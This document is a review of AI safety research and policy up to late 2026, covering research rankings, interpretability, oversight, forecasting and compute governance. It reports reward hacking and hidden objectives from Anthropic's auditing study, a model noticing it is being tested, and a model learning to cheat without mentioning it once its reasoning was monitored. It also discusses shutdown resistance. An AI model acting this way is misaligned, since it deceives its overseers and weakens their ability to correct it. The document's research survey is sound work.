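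Anthropic was also paying the consulting firm Accenture to work as an evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and some evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI reached in November with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Apollo would spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. OpenAI could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Apollo could publish what it learned from conversations with staff only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of what Altman had promised.

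### The bills of late 2026

In November a report that Newsom had commissioned recommended giving California the power to limit recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models. Hashim and colleagues attribute much of the new alarm to a report that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work, followed by similar evidence from OpenAI. Measurements of what AI can do had therefore helped create political demand for controls, as well as showing how companies could meet such demand.

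Three bills in Congress would set up a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Getting enough votes is a more immediate obstacle than technique. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the 2026 elections. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 and 67 votes, so even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, so public opinion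 was not the obstacle.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* concludes from such facts that another hour of advocacy now does more good than another hour of research. That may well be true in late 2026 for rules whose feasibility nobody disputes, but it is less convincing for the newest proposals. The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. To enforce that limit, officials would need a measure of capability that companies could neither dispute nor manipulate. The common scale that Ho and colleagues built from published test scores is a start, but it was not designed to withstand a company that wants a low score. Until researchers have something better, a company can reasonably object that the limit is too vague to obey.

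## Which research directions looked most tractable, and how they fared

In 2021, a researcher or donor deciding what to work on or fund could consult several published rankings of AI safety research. They differed on some of the most popular subjects, including interpretability, the study of how an AI system arrives at its outputs. None had an entry for controlling the supply of AI chips, which the United States began doing on a large scale in 2022.

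### Critch's scores

In November 2020 Critch scored ten areas of AI research on how much they helped prevent human extinction or a comparable disaster, how neglected they were in 2020, and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. The report behind them, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, had not ranked its research directions. The table shows his scores out of ten for five of the areas.

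| Area | Usefulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability (holding people and companies responsible for what their AI does) | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (using algorithms to make group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of goals and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Preference learning (teaching AI what people want) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

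Interpretability scored well mainly because of its effect on institutions. Critch feared that organisations relying heavily on AI would become opaque to one another, making it harder for them to cooperate and for governments to regulate them. Interpretability research could also help companies meet governance demands, and he expected the field to become less neglected as companies came to need it for their products.

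Preference learning got the lowest score. Critch thought companies would mostly use it to model their customers just well enough to sell them products and advertisements. He similarly objected that alignment research in general would let companies deploy powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about its use. His forecast that preference learning would become less neglected came true early. By 2023 the leading developers were all using a form of it, RLHF.

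### Two other guides

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) described 12 problems for machine-learning researchers and rated each from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Three dots for tractability meant that a large effort would be highly fruitful and there were obvious easy gains. Only three problems received this rating: detecting unusual inputs or behaviour, getting AI systems to act on values they have learned, and using machine learning to defend computers against attack.

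Interpretability was not on the list. Hendrycks explained in the *Alignment Newsletter* that the paper focused on narrower problems that were more tractable and neglected, such as making models honest and discovering abilities their makers had not noticed. *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, June 2022) included interpretability in a second table, under the name "transparency", with three dots for importance but only one each for neglectedness and tractability.

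The third guide, Open Philanthropy's October 2021 *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, offered up to $1 million over two years for projects in four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Open Philanthropy was worried about systems that people could not evaluate, and about systems that behaved well in training so that developers would release them. The grants came to about $14.5 million according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, but $16.6 million according to Good Ventures' entry of the same title.

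| Subject | Critch | Woodside and Hendrycks | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Very useful, fairly neglected | Important, but crowded and hard | Wanted proposals |
| Learning from human feedback | Hardly useful | Avoided learning preferences about tasks, which makes AI more capable | Wanted proposals |
| Honest AI | Not scored | Important and neglected | Wanted proposals |
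| Agent foundations | Somewhat useful, very neglected | Not listed | Outside the call, which was about deep learning |

People disagreed about interpretability partly because they defined it differently. Woodside and Hendrycks were judging a large field that included saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, and they considered nearly all of the field's work bad. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to reverse-engineer neural networks, which far fewer people were attempting.

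The guides also reflected different concerns. Open Philanthropy worried about a high alignment tax, which better human feedback might reduce. Critch thought better human feedback would hasten deployment. Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and chose problems that academics would recognise and reward. Even well-informed researchers gave his team contradictory advice, and some dismissed alignment problems that others considered the most important.

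### Interpretability

In the call's section on interpretability (Bergal and Beckstead 2021, *Interpretability*), Chris Olah compared a network's parameters to the machine code of a program. Testing can catch the problems that people think to test for, and Olah hoped that reading the parameters like code would reveal the others.

As an example, he described part of an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 in which one neuron detects wheels and another detects cars. The connections between them are positive only at the bottom of the car detector, where a car's wheels would be. By 2021 researchers had explained about 30% of that network's neurons. The largest circuit anyone had worked out had about 50,000 parameters, and GPT-3 had 3.5 million times as many.

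Another obstacle was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron for "female" excites one for "nurse" and suppresses one for "doctor", an auditor has probably found a bias. A connection is much harder to interpret if a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites another for cars, nurses and waterfalls. One explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

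Researchers later tried to separate these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each pattern of activity, h, as a sum of a few reusable patterns:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern that may correspond to a concept, and each f, which is zero or positive, measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training minimises the error in reconstructing h plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + … + fₙ), which pushes most f values to zero. In 2024 Anthropic used this method to extract millions of patterns from one of its commercial models. When researchers strengthened one that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

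The most ambitious recent result is the Jacobian lens, a tool for identifying concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages the effect of internal activity on later outputs over many contexts to work out which words that activity makes more likely. It can therefore detect a concept that influences an answer even if the model never mentions it.

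The concepts the lens finds make up what the team called the J-space. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) reports that the J-space had all five properties the team was looking for. The team compared it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the scientists who developed that theory, wrote an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and their questions led to further experiments while the paper was still in progress.

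For safety, the possibility of catching a model whose output conflicts with its internal reasoning matters more than the comparison with brains. But the lens detects what a model could put into words, and most of a model's processing happens outside the J-space, so the lens might miss a harmful habit that works automatically.

#### Is interpretability useful?

In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks listed many objections to interpretability research. They wrote that DARPA, the American military research agency, had spent tens of millions of dollars on it without getting solid results, and that researchers had no agreed measure of progress. Even labeling every neuron in a network might not explain how the whole network behaved, and a person might be unable to follow the reasoning of a much more intelligent system. They also complained that researchers had not met their own goals, such as finding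 a function that somebody else had hidden in a model.

In 2025, Anthropic ran the sort of test that Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended in 2021. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes how Anthropic trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, and asked four teams to discover what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams searched the training data as well as using interpretability, so interpretability was only partly responsible for their success.

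Paul Christiano responded to the worry about scale in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*. He thought the most exciting work was understanding a tiny part of a network in extreme detail, leaving the rest for later. A very capable model might learn to hide its thoughts, but he expected careful researchers to notice it learning to do so. Either way, he expected them to gain a lot from studying weaker models.

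In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at recognising harmful requests than a linear probe, a simpler method that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activity and is quick to train on labelled examples. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. By October 2026 the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) was distinguishing between three questions: whether the method recovers a model's real concepts, whether people can understand them, and whether they are useful.

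Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. He still wanted developers to use it as one safeguard among several, because other methods were unreliable too. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) makes a similar point about one of those other methods, arguing that testing how a model behaves is not enough to establish what governments want to know.

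Developers use some of this work. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025 and found signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed those signals, the model sometimes behaved worse. Google has put linear probes into its Gemini models to detect misuse. Probes take little compute, and developers can use them without understanding how the model works, so their success is only partly a success for the programme Olah described.

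The subject is also much less neglected now, as Critch predicted. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering neural networks alone, nearly as many as worked in the whole AI safety field in 2021.

### Overseeing answers that people cannot check

In December 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and its owners choose actions that lead to a video of a safe diamond.

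A thief could steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system would correctly predict a video that looks fine, but its internal activity may also represent the fact that the diamond is gone. To extract that information, the owners could train a second network, a "reporter", to answer questions by reading the first network's internal activity, using cases where people know the right answer.

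The difficulty is that two kinds of reporter do equally well in training. One translates what the system knows, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads everyone. More training examples do not help if people can label only the cases they understand. Rewarding simple reporters might not help either, because a model of human beliefs could be simpler than a translation of an alien way of thinking.

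The centre offered prizes for ideas in early 2022, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem. Later that year Burns and colleagues tried a different approach in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They searched a model's internal activity for something that behaves like truth, by giving it a statement and its opposite and minimising:

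[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

Here p(yes) is the probability that the statement is true, and p(no) is the probability that its opposite is true. The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second rules out answering 50% every time. The method used no correct answers, but it was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

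However, properties other than truth also fit the formula. When researchers at Google DeepMind added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each question, the method learned to tell which word it was. They also found that it could pick up the opinion of a character in the text instead of the facts, which is close to the problem of the reporter that repeats what people believe.

Methods that make checking easier have done better. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, two AI systems that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. Human judges who had not read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. A DeepMind study from the same year used AI judges and found that the benefit of hearing a debate, compared with answering directly, depended on the task. Both experiments used questions with known answers, so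 they didn't test whether the method works when nobody can check the answer.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described supervising AI on hard tasks as in some sense the same problem as supervising AI that is smarter than people. By then the tasks given to AI were becoming hard in practice, and developers were using AI systems to criticise answers and find mistakes in code, which helps people supervise work they would otherwise struggle to judge.

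None of the three guides had listed what became the most widely used form of oversight, reading a model's reasoning. This became possible from 2024, when developers trained models to reason at length in words before answering. In a 2025 OpenAI study, a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when the researchers penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. This oversight works only while models reason openly, and developers can accidentally train them not to.

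### Agent foundations

Work on agent foundations tries to define what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and reason about a world that contains it. Critch gave the area his highest score for educational value because it questions assumptions that other researchers take for granted. He also used a calculation to explain why exactness matters. If people run some AI-related operation a million times, they need to be about 99.99994% sure of each run to be just 55% sure that none causes a disaster. Testing alone can hardly provide that much confidence.

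He thought that about half of the world's progress in the area came from MIRI. In 2021, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant published a theory called finite factored sets, which offers a way to infer which of several events came first using only the probabilities of their combinations. After turning to policy, MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, and some of the researchers continued elsewhere.

One later result has a clear link to safety. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its surroundings, and that others can recover this model from the agent's choices. If the proof applies to real systems, a capable agent contains something like the hidden knowledge about the diamond. Recovering it from a system as large as a language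 model could still be difficult.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley returned to the shutdown problem, which MIRI had failed to solve. He proposed agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier or later, but have ordinary preferences about what they do in the time they have. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to avoid or cause a shutdown. He and colleagues trained simple agents in small artificial worlds to behave roughly this way. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer uses the method, and the agents were far too weak to test whether it would still work in a system that could resist shutdown.

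### Forecasting

In 2020 Cotra circulated a draft report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation training such a system would take, and then asked when someone could afford it.

Cotra's lowest estimate was based on a human childhood. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person takes about a billion seconds (roughly 30 years) to grow up and learn a profession, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. The highest estimate, about 10⁴¹, was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra gave these two estimates a combined weight of only 15%. Most of the rest went to estimates of how much training a neural network comparable to a brain would need.

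Choosing evolution rather than childhood as the comparison adds more than 40 years if spending on training doubles every two years, while the price of computation and the amount of it that algorithms need both halve every two and a half years. These rates are close to what Cotra assumed for the near future. At these rates, developers can afford a tenfold larger task about every two and a half years, and the two comparisons are 17 powers of ten apart.

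Cotra's median date for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution was about 2050. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers work too differently for a comparison between them to give a date. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised the probability of such AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One reason was that she now thought AI that could take over AI research might be enough, because it would soon develop the remaining capabilities. Nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution had happened by late 2026, so it is too early to tell which date was better. But her median moved ten years in two years, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether research should wait.

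Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote Open Philanthropy's section on measuring risks, arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI test scores for June 2022.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

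The forecasters underestimated how fast language models would improve and slightly overestimated progress on the robustness test, the only one of the three that measured a safety property. Three tests are a small sample, but anyone who planned safety research around those forecasts would have expected more time than they had.

Better measurements, such as the common scale that Ho and colleagues built, have since made the trend easier to describe. Forecasts of this kind have shaped what donors fund, which was the use Karnofsky had in mind for strategy research. Developers also make forecasts, but mainly to decide how large a model to train. It is hard to name a safety decision that a company made because of Cotra's report.

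### Compute governance

Compute governance is policy that works by controlling the chips used to train and run AI. Chips suit this purpose because they are physical, countable and hard to make. A Dutch company, ASML, alone makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. A government that wants to limit who can train a very large model can start with a short list of suppliers.

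The rankings touched on oversight of computing power without listing it as a research direction. Critch, explaining why accountability scored so highly, pointed out that a drug company needs permission to develop dangerous viruses and must accept outside inspections, whereas a technology company could do almost anything with its computers in private. European law had begun to regulate companies' use of data, but he thought companies should also have to account for their use of computing power, since DeepMind's AlphaZero had become superhuman at chess without learning from any human games. Woodside and Hendrycks mentioned tracking AI chips in a discussion of how to stop one AI system from overpowering the rest.

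Policy moved faster in this research direction than in any other. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia designed slower versions to comply, and the government tightened the rules a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a highly competitive model, released in December 2024, on some of those slower chips. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip.

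Computing power also determines which developers some safety laws apply to. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶. These limits are easy to check but go out of date as algorithms improve. The 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress implies that algorithms become roughly 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match a model that needed 10²⁵ operations with about 10²⁴ two and a half years later.

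Developers have to comply with these rules, but it is hard to tell how much the research contributed to them. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy helped found with $55 million, published detailed studies of the chip supply chain before the export rules, and some of its staff went on to work in the White House. But the American government mainly wanted to stay ahead of China's military, and might well have restricted chips without this research. The controls may also have made the race worse by pushing China to build its own chip industry. MIRI's policy researchers wanted governments to use chips to enforce an international limit on AI, but none was doing so by late 2026.

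### Expected and actual progress

Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 areas in its next large call for technical safety research, up from four in 2021, and planned to spend roughly $40 million on it over five months. The table compares what people expected of the five directions around 2021 with what had happened by late 2026.

| Direction | Expected around 2021 | By late 2026 | Do developers use it? | Is the progress disputed? |
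|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Valuable, but guides disagreed about tractability | Tools find some concepts and hidden goals in large models; no full explanation of one | Yes, in audits and misuse detection | **Yes:** simple probes often do as well, and detection of deception is unreliable |
| Oversight of hard-to-check answers | Worth funding; no known solution for the worst case | Useful aids for human judges; the diamond problem is still open | Yes, especially AI critics and monitoring of written reasoning | **Yes:** most tests use questions that somebody can check |
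| Agent foundations | Neglected and slow | A few relevant theorems and small experiments | No known use | **Partly:** the proofs hold, but their relevance to real systems is uncertain |
| Forecasting | Could guide donors and researchers | Better measurements; long-range dates moved by a decade | Mostly for planning larger models | **Yes:** the long-range forecasts remain untested |
| Compute governance | Missing from the three guides | Export controls, and legal thresholds based on computing power | Yes, because the law requires it | **Yes:** over the role of research and the effect on competition with China |
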